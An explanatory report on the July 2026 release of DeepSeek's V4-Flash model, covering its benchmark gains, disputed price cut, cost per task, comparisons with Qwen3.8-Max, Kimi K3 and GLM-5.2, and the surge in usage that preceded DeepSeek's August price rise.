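The official version has the same architecture and size as the preview, and DeepSeek attributes its better results largely to a new round of post-training. Some listings give it 304 billion parameters instead of 284 billion because they count the drafting module, which DeepSeek now includes in the download. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, describes the model's structure as identical to that of an earlier download that combined V4-Flash with DSpark.

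DeepSeek trained the preview version of V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens of text, then post-trained it in two stages. In the first, it made more than ten specialist models, each for a field such as mathematics, coding or agent work. It trained each specialist on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model answered the same question several times and the training reinforced the answers that scored better than the others.

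DeepSeek then combined the specialists' skills in one model by having it answer practice questions and training it to answer more like the relevant specialist.

DeepSeek has not explained how the new round differed, but it may have used more and better practice tasks. According to the September report on V4.1-Flash, that model's post-training used no new algorithm, and all the substantive changes were in the data, including large numbers of automatically generated tasks for agents.

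Because the architecture stayed the same, each token cost DeepSeek about as much to produce as before. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its full set of tests, the new version used about 206 million output tokens, 12% fewer than the preview.

### Scores before and after

DeepSeek published results for nine tests of agent work, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) reproduces. The two DSBench tests are DeepSeek's own.

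| Test | What the model has to do | April preview | 31 July version | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Solve software-engineering problems | 7.3 | 54.4 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal | 61.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole code project from a written description | 39.4 | 54.2 | 69.7 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws in software | 38.7 | 76.7 | 83.1 |
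| Toolathlon-Verified | Carry out tasks with many different software tools | 49.7 | 70.3 | 76.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete difficult tasks as an agent | 15.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench | Automate office work | 10.8 | 25.1 | 27.2 |
| DSBench-FullStack | Develop complete applications | 37.0 | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| DSBench-Hard | Solve difficult coding problems | 25.8 | 59.6 | 71.7 |

The new version also beat the preview of V4-Pro on all nine tests, although V4-Pro uses nearly four times as many parameters per token. The new version beat Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on all eight tests for which DeepSeek gave a GLM score. Claude Opus 4.8 remained ahead on every test, by half a point to more than 15 points.

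The preview could already write code before the jump on DeepSWE. It had scored 79.0 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source projects. The new training seems to have improved the model's ability to finish harder jobs more than its basic coding skill.

DeepSeek ran the coding tests under favourable conditions. It used its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness, in a minimal mode. It also set the model to maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which the model writes the most before answering. DeepSeek had not yet released the software, so outsiders could not repeat the tests exactly. They also could not check the two DSBench results.

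The effort setting may not have mattered much for coding. The preview scored 56.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at maximum effort and 56.6 one level down. Effort mattered far more on BrowseComp, a web search test, where the scores were 73.2 and 53.5.

Scores for the same model can also vary between reports. V4-Flash scored 25.1 on AutomationBench in the July results and 37.7 in DeepSeek's September report, possibly because the two scores come from different versions of the test.

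### Outside tests

Independent tests confirm most of the improvement. Artificial Analysis measured 79% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up 17 points from the preview. DeepSeek reported a slightly higher score of 82.7%, but its score for the preview was almost the same as the 62% implied by Artificial Analysis's figures.

V4-Flash's score rose from 40 to 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. V4-Pro scored 44. Among other open-weights models, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 led with 57.

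V4-Flash improved on every test in the index, with the largest gains in agent work. Its rating on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models on tasks from professions such as law and finance, rose from 1189 to 1559. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 370-point lead wins about nine comparisons out of ten. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4-Flash gained only one point, to 91%.

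The website Arena ranks models for web development by having developers choose the better of two models' results for the same task. V4-Flash, running at high rather than maximum effort, entered the ranking in seventh place with 1,577 points, third among open-weights models, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives the model, also at high effort, a score of 63.95% on the firm's index, which put it 14th of 42 models.

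### Where the model still trailed

V4-Flash remained weak on factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, the same share as the preview. When it did not know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of saying so. It answered about 53% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer about 10%.

V4-Flash's smaller size is a likely reason it recalls fewer facts than V4-Pro, since larger models can retain more from their training. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the V4-Flash preview scored 34.1, against 57.9 for V4-Pro and 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

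The gap is also much wider on the hardest agent tests than on the ones DeepSeek chose for the July release. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a score of 7.6 for V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 3.0, against 43.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 34.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, V4-Flash scored 7.0 and Opus 5 scored 51.8. On ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills, V4-Flash scored 1.8 and Sol scored 33.7.

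V4-Flash works only with text, so it cannot process a screenshot of a web page it has just built. It can also be slow to respond at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis measured a 44-second wait before the first word of an answer.

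## The release of 31 July: what was cut and what was not

DeepSeek left V4-Flash's prices unchanged when it released the official version. On 2 July its price page listed $0.14 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.28 for output, and developers paid the same in early August. Artificial Analysis published its test results on the day of the release and described the prices as unchanged from the April version. The price changes before and after the release were a cut in the cache-hit price on 26 April and an increase in mid-August. Rai gives the output price as $0.28 until that increase.

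Several news outlets nevertheless reported a cut. Semafor put it at 50%. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) said DeepSeek was "further reducing API costs". *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后*, from the Chinese technology publication 大模型之家 (2026), contrasted Moonshot's price increase with what it described as price cuts by DeepSeek.

### Where the 50% probably came from

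Semafor did not state which two prices it had compared. The table shows the likely candidates and how much each would save a developer.

| Comparison | Fresh input and output | Cached input | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash in July → V4-Flash in early August | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| V4-Flash at launch in April → V4-Flash in early August | 0% | 90% | 66% |
| V4-Pro → V4-Flash, both in early August | 68% | 23% | 63% |
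| V4-Flash's planned peak rate → its actual price | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The price of V4-Flash was 50% lower only in comparison with the planned peak rate. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid July with new peak time API pricing* (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to start charging double at peak hours with the official release, but V4-Flash came out without the surcharge. A company in Beijing that had budgeted $0.28 and $0.56 for its working hours paid half of that, but no less than it had paid in July.

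Other customers gained less, even compared with the plan. A service that ran evenly around the clock paid about 23% less than it would have under the plan, and a company that used the model only during American office hours saved nothing.

Semafor also mentioned the pause in peak pricing, but described it as a separate concession on top of the 50% cut. It probably counted the same change twice, because two separate reductions would have brought V4-Flash's prices down to $0.07 and $0.14, which DeepSeek never listed.

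"Pause" may also be too strong. According to 叶, DeepSeek had not announced a starting date by 1 August. It had tied the plan to the official version of V4, and on 31 July it released only the smaller of the two models, so it may have been waiting for the larger one. The official V4-Pro has the version number 0813, which suggests a date of 13 August, the day DeepSeek announced its new peak rates.

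Caixin's vaguer claim is easier to defend, because the new version used 12% fewer output tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, so the same work could cost slightly less. 叶 also wrote that the cost of tokens had fallen sharply, but was comparing prices with April's and used V4-Pro's cached input as the main example. That price fell from 1 yuan to 0.025 yuan per million tokens through cuts DeepSeek made in the spring.

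### A better model at the same price

V4-Flash improved while its price stayed the same, so the price of a given level of ability fell. Most of the model's ten-point gain on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index came from agent work.

The index is a weighted average, so each test's contribution to the increase is the model's gain on that test multiplied by the test's weight. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a weight of 16% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so V4-Flash's 17-point gain on it added 2.7 points to the index score. Its gain on a test of handling bank customers' requests with software tools added 1.1 points. GDPval-AA v2, the test of professional tasks, has the largest weight, 20%. Artificial Analysis converts the test's ratings into scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. V4-Flash's score rose from 34% to 53%, which added 3.7 points.

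These three tests make up half of the index and account for about three-quarters of the improvement. Accuracy on factual questions has a weight of 8% and added nothing. After 31 July, companies got much more for their money if they wanted a coding agent, but little more if they wanted a model to recall facts.

### Three cents per task

Artificial Analysis introduced its cost per task in June 2026. It runs all the tasks in the nine tests and counts the tokens of each kind, including the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It multiplies these by the company's prices to get the cost of each test, then divides by the number of tasks in that test. Finally, it averages the results with the same weights as in the index:

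cost per task = sum over all tests of (weight of the test × cost of the test / number of tasks in the test)

For example, if one test cost 6 cents per task and had a weight of 60%, and another cost 1 cent per task and had a weight of 40%, the weighted average would be 4 cents per task.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* misreported V4-Flash's 3-cent figure as the cost of the full set of tests. The 206 million output tokens alone cost about $58.

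The table shows the cost per task beside the list price for output. The costs for Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from Gulf Times, and those for GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash come from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Multiple of V4-Flash's price | Cost per task | Multiple of V4-Flash's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | 1 | $0.03 | 1 |
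| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 4.3 | $0.05 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $7.50 | 27 | $0.50 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 54 | $0.86 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 107 | $1.86 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 179 | $3.15 | 105 |

The cost ratios are approximate because the 3-cent figure is rounded. Fable 5 could cost from 90 to 126 times as much as V4-Flash.

Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are the closest comparisons, since they scored 51 and 50 on the index. If OpenAI's 80% price cut applied equally to every kind of token, a task on Luna cost about 25 cents before the cut. The cost per task at a score of about 50 therefore fell from 25 cents to 5 cents on 30 July, and to 3 cents the next day. OpenAI was responsible for most of that fall, although Luna still cost more than V4-Flash. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis measured a wider gap, with V4-Flash about 60% cheaper than Luna, which would put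 Luna at about 7 cents.

### Why the gap in list prices is wider

Against every model in the table, V4-Flash has a smaller advantage in cost per task than in output price, partly because users also pay for input. Sol costs 107 times as much as V4-Flash for output, 36 times as much for fresh input and 179 times as much for cached input. Artificial Analysis's standard mix is seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. In that mix, a million tokens cost $4.35 on Sol and about $0.06 on V4-Flash, a ratio of 75.

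The measured ratio was even lower, at 62, probably because V4-Flash used more tokens for the same tasks. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives a ratio of 40 from prices alone, compared with 29 in the tests. The median model needed 99 million output tokens for the full set of tests, less than half as many as V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), an analysis of the release by the engineering blog yage.ai.

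Comparing output prices therefore exaggerates how much cheaper V4-Flash is to use. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* compared V4-Flash's 28 cents with the $25 Anthropic charges for the same amount of output from Claude Opus 4.8, which is 89 times as much. But Artificial Analysis had measured Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task in June, about 59 times V4-Flash's later figure.

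### What the three cents leave out

The cost per task includes every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Buyers also pay for a second attempt when the first fails, and often for a person to check the result. yage.ai argues that they should look at the cost per accepted task, which is the total they spend to get a usable result.

V4-Flash can create extra work of this kind. The blog cites engineers who found that the model often made formatting mistakes when calling software tools, such as sending a list as text or turning a file name into a web link. These mistakes can make an agent fail unless developers add a program to repair them.

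V4-Flash is $3.12 cheaper per task than Fable 5, which is the cost of about three minutes of work by an employee at $60 an hour. A company that spends more than three extra minutes per task correcting V4-Flash would spend less overall with Fable 5. Against Kimi K3, the break-even point is about 50 seconds.

The low price is most useful for tasks where a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on new code or checking the format of extracted data. yage.ai recommends V4-Flash for such work and a stronger model for planning. In long tasks without checks, the model can make an early mistake and keep building on it for half an hour, using nearly 100,000 tokens.

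User reports fit this division. 大模型之家 had V4-Flash repair a news-source monitoring system that had lost most of its matches. The model found and fixed the fault on the first attempt, in under three minutes, for an estimated 0.27 yuan, or about 4 cents. Further work on duplicate entries brought the total to 0.88 yuan. According to the blog yage.ai, the software company Lindy cut its model costs by about 90% when it moved its hosted agents to DeepSeek. But the blog also cites a developer who made a similar switch and whose agents then took much longer, used more tokens and still needed human review.

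Cost per task leaves out speed as well. A developer who spoke to 叶 gave V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol the same job, running each model in different agent software. V4-Flash finished in 40 seconds and Sol in 107. He found Sol's result better but V4-Flash's good enough to use.

### The "DeepSeek death zone"

Artificial Analysis plots each model's index score against its cost per task. In the version Willison described, the score is on the vertical axis and the cost is on the horizontal one, so models with high scores and low costs appear at the top left. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 3 cents to 30 cents is the same as from 30 cents to $3. A dotted "Pareto line" connects the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. V4-Flash was on this line at the far left, with 50 points at about 2.8 cents.

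Every model below and to the right of that point is both weaker and more expensive than V4-Flash. 凤凰网's *中国AI闪电战* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, calls this area the "DeepSeek death zone", and Sunil (2026) used the phrase in a headline the same day, *Chinese AI advances create ‘death zone’ for US rivals*. On the chart itself, Artificial Analysis marks only the line and the "most attractive quadrant". 大模型之家 found a similar expression, 斩杀线 ("kill line"), in Chinese discussions of the release.

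The argument behind the phrase is that buyers who care only about score and cost have no reason to choose a model in the zone, so its maker has to cut the price or build a better model. MiniMax M3 and the older GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were in the zone, all at around ten times V4-Flash's cost. DeepSeek's own V4-Pro, which scored 44 and had cost 4 cents per task in June, was also there.

The leading American models scored too high to fall in the zone, although Sunil's headline mentions American rivals. Luna was outside it by one point. The zone mainly threatened makers of mid-range models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that many business workflows do not need the best model, which makes the middle of the market worth competing for.

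A model in the zone can still be useful. The index covers only text, and V4-Flash cannot serve customers who need a model to read images. Others may need better factual knowledge or a supplier outside China. The zone also depends on prices, which can change within weeks. At the peak rates on DeepSeek's price list since mid-August, the same tasks would cost at least 9 cents on V4-Flash. If Luna's cost stayed at 5 to 7 cents, V4-Flash was then in Luna's zone during peak hours.

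### Was DeepSeek trying to regain market share?

Semafor wrote that the cut, along with the pause in peak pricing, "suggests" DeepSeek was competing for market share, but it quoted nobody at DeepSeek. This inference is much weaker if there was no cut.

DeepSeek had lost the unusual position it held in early 2025, when its R1 model made it famous around the world. 凤凰网's *3美分vs3美元* (2026) describes a market that has since filled with competitors, including ByteDance, Alibaba and start-ups such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu.

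V4-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in late May, but by 28 July Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had taken first place, according to 叶. V4-Flash was second, followed by Tencent's Hy3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Xiaomi had cut its prices to match DeepSeek's in May, so DeepSeek may well have lost some price-sensitive customers to it. But V4-Flash could have dropped to second place while its own use grew, and the ranking does not show whether DeepSeek's share of traffic fell from May's 23.1%.

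American companies had lost more ground on OpenRouter. Chinese models overtook American ones there in early June and had about 63.5% of the traffic in the four weeks to 26 July, against 35.5% for American models. *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) linked the move to the rising cost of American AI. So outside China, DeepSeek was probably still gaining customers from American companies while it competed with Xiaomi and Tencent for the cheapest work. OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to DeepSeek's position in China.

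The release could do little to win back users of DeepSeek's free chatbot, because DeepSeek upgraded only the V4-Flash API that day, not its website.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described its prices in terms of costs, according to 大模型之家. He said that API income covers the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months, which the company considers a reasonable profit. DeepSeek does not appear to have named market share as its aim, and it had a reason to avoid talk of a price war. The Chinese state, a significant investor, has warned technology companies against "involution", its word for competition so fierce that it destroys profits.

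On 6 August, six days after the release, DeepSeek warned customers of a large price increase, which is also hard to reconcile with a campaign for market share. It probably did want more developers to use V4-Flash, not least because it was seeking another 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from investors at the time. It offered them a better model at the old price, but did not keep that price for long.

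## Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and the dearer Chinese models

DeepSeek released V4-Flash on 31 July 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Reuters covered both in one report that day, but the models were at opposite ends of the Chinese price range. The standard agent session cost $0.12 on V4-Flash and $3.98 on Qwen3.8-Max.

Sources differ slightly on Alibaba's release dates. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts the launch on 2 August, probably because it was still Sunday in the United States. Reuters reported that the model was due the following week, but only the weights were still to come. Developers could use the API at once, according to Alibaba (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* dates the release of the weights to 12 August.

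### What Alibaba released

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. That is about seven times as many as V4-Flash uses, so each token takes about seven times as much arithmetic.

Its KV cache is also much larger. Of the model's 92 layers, 69 keep a fixed-size record of the earlier text. The other 23 use ordinary attention and each store 2,048 numbers per token, according to specifications published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. That makes about 47,000 numbers per token. Even at one byte per number, the cache would be thirteen times the size of V4-Flash's, so Alibaba would find it hard to match DeepSeek's price for cached input.

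Unlike V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video as well as text. It can take in up to a million tokens at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) equates this to more than 200 pages of text or about 100 hours of footage. The page count is far too low, since Artificial Analysis equates 262,000 tokens with 393 pages, and a million tokens would then be about 1,500 pages. China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) cites several sources as saying that Tesla was testing Alibaba's latest model in its cars in China.

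Qwen3.8-Max entered Arena's text ranking in fifth place, behind Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Claude Opus, and was the highest-ranked Chinese model. It came second for visual material and fourth for web development, where Kimi K3 was one of the models ahead of it.

Alibaba also described a software project that the model worked on for 16 days without human help. The task was to build from scratch a self-improving program for running agents. The model wrote and tested code, read the logs and used feedback from users, and Alibaba published the result as oh-my-cli. This was an internal test, and Alibaba's announcement doesn't give the number of tokens used or the cost.

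In the companies' own results for agent work, the more expensive models lead V4-Flash by a surprisingly small margin. The table combines DeepSeek's July results with those published by Qwen and by Kimi (2026), Moonshot's website for its models.

| Test | V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 46.2 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
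| Toolathlon-Verified | 70.3 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| AutomationBench | 25.1 | 12.9 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

Qwen3.8-Max was also only about two points ahead of V4-Flash on NL2Repo and Agents' Last Exam. The companies used different agent software, and perhaps different versions of some tests, so a two-point gap means little. These differences are less likely to explain Kimi K3's 13-point lead over V4-Flash on DeepSWE.

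Artificial Analysis found a wider gap between Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Flash. On GDPval-AA v2, its test of professional tasks, Qwen3.8-Max was rated 1,739 and V4-Flash 1,559. A model with that lead wins about three out of four comparisons.

### Open weights, with conditions

Alibaba had kept the weights of its Max models private since the line began in January 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was the first whose weights it released, but the downloadable version handles only text, and users cannot switch off its reasoning. It accepts 262,000 tokens by default, which users can extend to about a million.

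The licence is also stricter than the MIT licence on V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Companies must credit Qwen if their product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Companies that sell access to the model, or sell coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement with Alibaba once that business earns more than $50 million a year.

These terms protect Alibaba's price because large resellers of Qwen3.8-Max have to negotiate with Alibaba first. DeepSeek requires no such permission for V4-Flash, so large resellers can undercut its price. Smaller companies may resell Qwen3.8-Max freely, but few have the machines to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis lists four companies, including Alibaba, that offer the open version through an API.

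### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) reported. It opened the model's weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which SemiAnalysis estimates it uses 104 billion per token. Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than eight times as much as V4-Flash. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 connected chips.

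Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out about a month before Kimi K3 and is much smaller. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists it at 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is the source of the API prices used below. Zhipu's headline figure for this family of models is 744 billion.

Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens, and V4-Flash's prices are from early August. The index scores and costs per task for the three more expensive models come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

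| | V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 753 billion | 2.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 40 billion | 95 billion | 104 billion |
| Cache hit | $0.0028 | $0.26 | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| Cache miss | $0.14 | $1.40 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Output | $0.28 | $4.40 | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| Agent session | $0.12 | $3.61 | $3.98 | $5.85 |
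| Intelligence Index | 50 | 51 | 56 | 57 |
| Cost per task | $0.03 | $0.57 | $1.14 | $0.86 |

Cached input accounts for much of the difference in cost. A cache hit on the three more expensive models costs about 90 to 107 times as much as on V4-Flash, and cache hits make up 60% of the bill for the session on Qwen3.8-Max. The session assumes that 95% of the input comes from the cache. Moonshot says only that its cache hit rate for coding is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the session on Kimi K3 would cost $7.20.

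In China, Alibaba charges 12 yuan for fresh input, 1.5 yuan for cached input and 36 yuan for output, so the session costs about 24 yuan, or $3.32. The fresh input and output prices are unchanged from the previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

Customers abroad did get a 20% price cut on fresh input and output. The Decoder reports that cached input also fell, from $0.50 to $0.25, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* had already listed it at $0.25. The agent session became 41% cheaper if The Decoder is right, or 9% cheaper if cached input already cost $0.25.

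### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Although Alibaba cut its international prices, the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index more than doubled, from $0.53 for Qwen3.7-Max to $1.14 for Qwen3.8-Max. The new model takes many more steps per task. On the test of professional tasks, it took 64 steps, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and used fifteen times as much input.

The input grew faster than the number of steps because an agent resends its whole history each time. If every step adds the same amount of text, the second request contains two portions, the third contains three, and so on:

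total input = s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) / 2

Here *s* is the text added at each step and *n* is the number of steps. The total is 105 times *s* for 14 steps and 2,080 times *s* for 64 steps, about twenty times as much. The measured increase was a little smaller, perhaps because the new model added less text at each step.

The extra work improved the results. Qwen3.8-Max scored ten points more than its predecessor on the index and overtook Kimi K3 on professional tasks. It also set a record of 51.3% on the test of bank customers' requests. But Kimi K3 scored one point more overall and cost 25% less per task, even though every kind of token costs at least 1.2 times as much on Kimi K3. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, Qwen3.8-Max must have used at least about 1.6 times as many per task.

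The new model was worse than the old one on factual questions. It still answered about 31% correctly, but when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one 40% of the time, up from 23%. V4-Flash answered slightly more questions correctly, but when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one about 84% of the time.

GLM-5.2 was the hardest to justify on price. It scored one point more than V4-Flash at 19 times the cost per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for about 5 cents a task. Within weeks, Zhipu replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. GLM-5.3 was released on 14 August and scored 60, the same as Kimi K3 by then.

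Alibaba updated Qwen3.8-Max on 2 September to improve its coding, image analysis and tool use. Nordqvist's *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools* (2026) reports that the price stayed at $2 and $6. Alibaba said the update raised the model's Arena score for web development by 22 points to 1,691, enough for first place, TechNode reported. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists this version as proprietary, so the open weights are those of the August model. It also gives a cost of $10.03 per task, but on a later and harder set of tests. Alibaba has since released a successor, Qwen4 Max.

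### Charging more for more ability

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu set their prices well above DeepSeek's but below those of the leading American models. Qwen3.8-Max costs 40% as much as Claude Opus for input and 24% as much for output. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs 60% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for input and half as much for output. Moonshot admitted at launch that K3 still trailed Sol and Claude Fable 5, which gave it a reason to charge less.

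This was a change for Moonshot. The commentator handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, described its earlier K2 models as offering top-level ability at a discount and K3 as priced to match its rank. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* went further and saw the end of very cheap Chinese AI. That was premature, because V4-Flash came out two weeks later at its old price. Moonshot did hold its own price, however, and its price page still showed the July rates on 27 October.

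Extra computation explains only part of the higher prices. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, but the agent session costs 47 times as much. For Qwen3.8-Max, the multiples are seven for active parameters and 32 for cost, and for GLM-5.2 they are three and 29. Larger KV caches and smaller batches probably explain part of the difference. The rest can fund development or be kept as profit.

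Customers who already pay American prices can still save a great deal. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 the default tools for its engineers. China Daily reported that Coinbase cut its AI costs by nearly half, although better caching and automatic switching between models also contributed.

### Why Alibaba can sell both kinds

Alibaba also gives away small models. Soon after Qwen3.8-Max, it released Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a consumer's computer and scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Luna. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it commercially. Alibaba later added a cheap hosted model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

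Alibaba can afford this range because it also rents out computers. A company that downloads a free Qwen model needs computers to run it and may rent them from Alibaba, while one that uses Qwen3.8-Max through the API pays Alibaba for the model and the computing together. Feifei Li, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, presented models, software tools and infrastructure as a single offer in Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*. In May, Liu reported a forecast that AI products would overtake ordinary computing as the cloud division's largest source of revenue in about a year.

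Moonshot and Zhipu have no cloud business on that scale, so they have much less to fall back on if customers decide that a cheaper model will do.

Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong on 3 August. Reuters linked the rise to Qwen3.8-Max's quick climb up the rankings. Customers had had only hours to try the model, so the rise reflected expectations rather than sales.

Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su thinks many business workflows need only a good-enough model, which counts against the strategy. If he is right, the more expensive models are competing for a fairly small share of the work, and V4-Flash could do much of the rest for a few cents a task.

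Even so, Qwen3.8-Max is worth the extra $1.11 per task if it saves an employee at $60 an hour more than 67 seconds of checking and corrections. This is plausible for long professional tasks, where its lead was widest, and unlikely for sorting emails or extracting dates from invoices.

Whether a model is good enough also depends on what a company used before. In an article about Kimi K3, the most expensive of these four models, Fortune (2026) called Chinese AI "cheap enough and good enough" for American start-ups and large corporations. K3 may be the affordable option for a company with a large bill from Anthropic.

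## The surge in use and DeepSeek's price rise of 17 August

On 1 August, the day after its official release, V4-Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with many companies' models. Five days later DeepSeek warned developers of a price increase. On 17 August, Beijing time, it began charging about two to four times as much for a typical agent session. By early September, use of all DeepSeek's models on OpenCode had fallen to 3 to 4 trillion tokens a day.

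### Growth on OpenCode and OpenRouter

In June, before the release, OpenCode already had 13 million monthly users and handled 7 trillion tokens a day across all models, more than OpenRouter did, according to Huxiu's *OpenCode在Claude Code等巨头夹缝中崛起* (2026).

OpenCode said that free trials accounted for 5 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens used on 1 August, and paying developers for the other 3 trillion (吕, 2026, *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶*). Its chief executive, Jay V, wrote that day that use had grown by 30% in one day, as had new subscriptions to the company's OpenCode Go plan. If he meant use of V4-Flash, the model was already handling about 6 trillion tokens a day just before the release.

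Usage kept rising, and on 16 August Jay V offered about 15 trillion tokens of daily traffic to any provider that could beat DeepSeek's new prices, according to mranand, who writes a newsletter on AI. That figure may cover every model on OpenCode, not just DeepSeek's, since the whole platform handled 16 trillion tokens on 10 September. The founder of Command Code, another coding agent, was looking for cheaper providers for 12 trillion tokens.

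Growth on OpenRouter was steadier. V4-Flash processed 3.43 trillion tokens there in one week in late May. By early July the weekly figure was 5.3 trillion, according to the website The State of AI. In the week from 27 July to 2 August it was 7.22 trillion, and V4-Flash ranked first on the platform. That was about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 20 trillion tokens a week.

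Chinese news reports attributed that first place to the official version, but it was available for only the last three days of the week. TechNode also lists V4-Flash-0731 separately, elsewhere in the top six, so the 7.22 trillion may belong mainly to the April version. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts the use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter at 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 21 trillion a week. The whole platform handled that much per week in August, so the figure probably dates from later in the year.

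V4-Flash's high volume brought in little money. The State of AI compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenRouter, where users paid an average of about 6 cents per million tokens for V4-Flash and $1.37 for Opus. Users therefore spent about $320,000 a week on 5.3 trillion V4-Flash tokens and about $2.7 million a week on 2 trillion Opus tokens.

### Discounts on top of a low price

Several V4-Flash resellers charged less than DeepSeek or offered the model for free. The Chinese AI news outlet 量子位 (2026) reported that Nous Portal sold it at a tenth of the normal price for seven days. At that price, the standard agent session cost a little over one cent. Cline, an open-source coding agent, gave its users a free allowance, then tripled it after checking the bill a few days later.

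If the 5 trillion free tokens on OpenCode had the same mix as the standard session, they would have cost about $62,000 at DeepSeek's old prices. That is a modest sum for a company with annual revenue of nearly $60 million that wants to attract subscribers, though the giveaway could not have gone on for long.

Demand also grew on Ollama, a platform best known for letting people run models on their own computers. The company called V4-Flash-0731 its fastest-growing model ever by token use and was adding capacity in the United States and Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026).

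The free offers make the surge a poor measure of what developers would pay for V4-Flash, because people will run agents on almost any task when the tokens are free.

### From the warning to the new rates

On 6 August, DeepSeek notified API customers to expect a fairly large price increase but did not give the new prices or a date. TechCentral.ie reported that the developer Michael Guo thought the timing was risky because new models from Meta and OpenAI offered similar performance at competitive prices.

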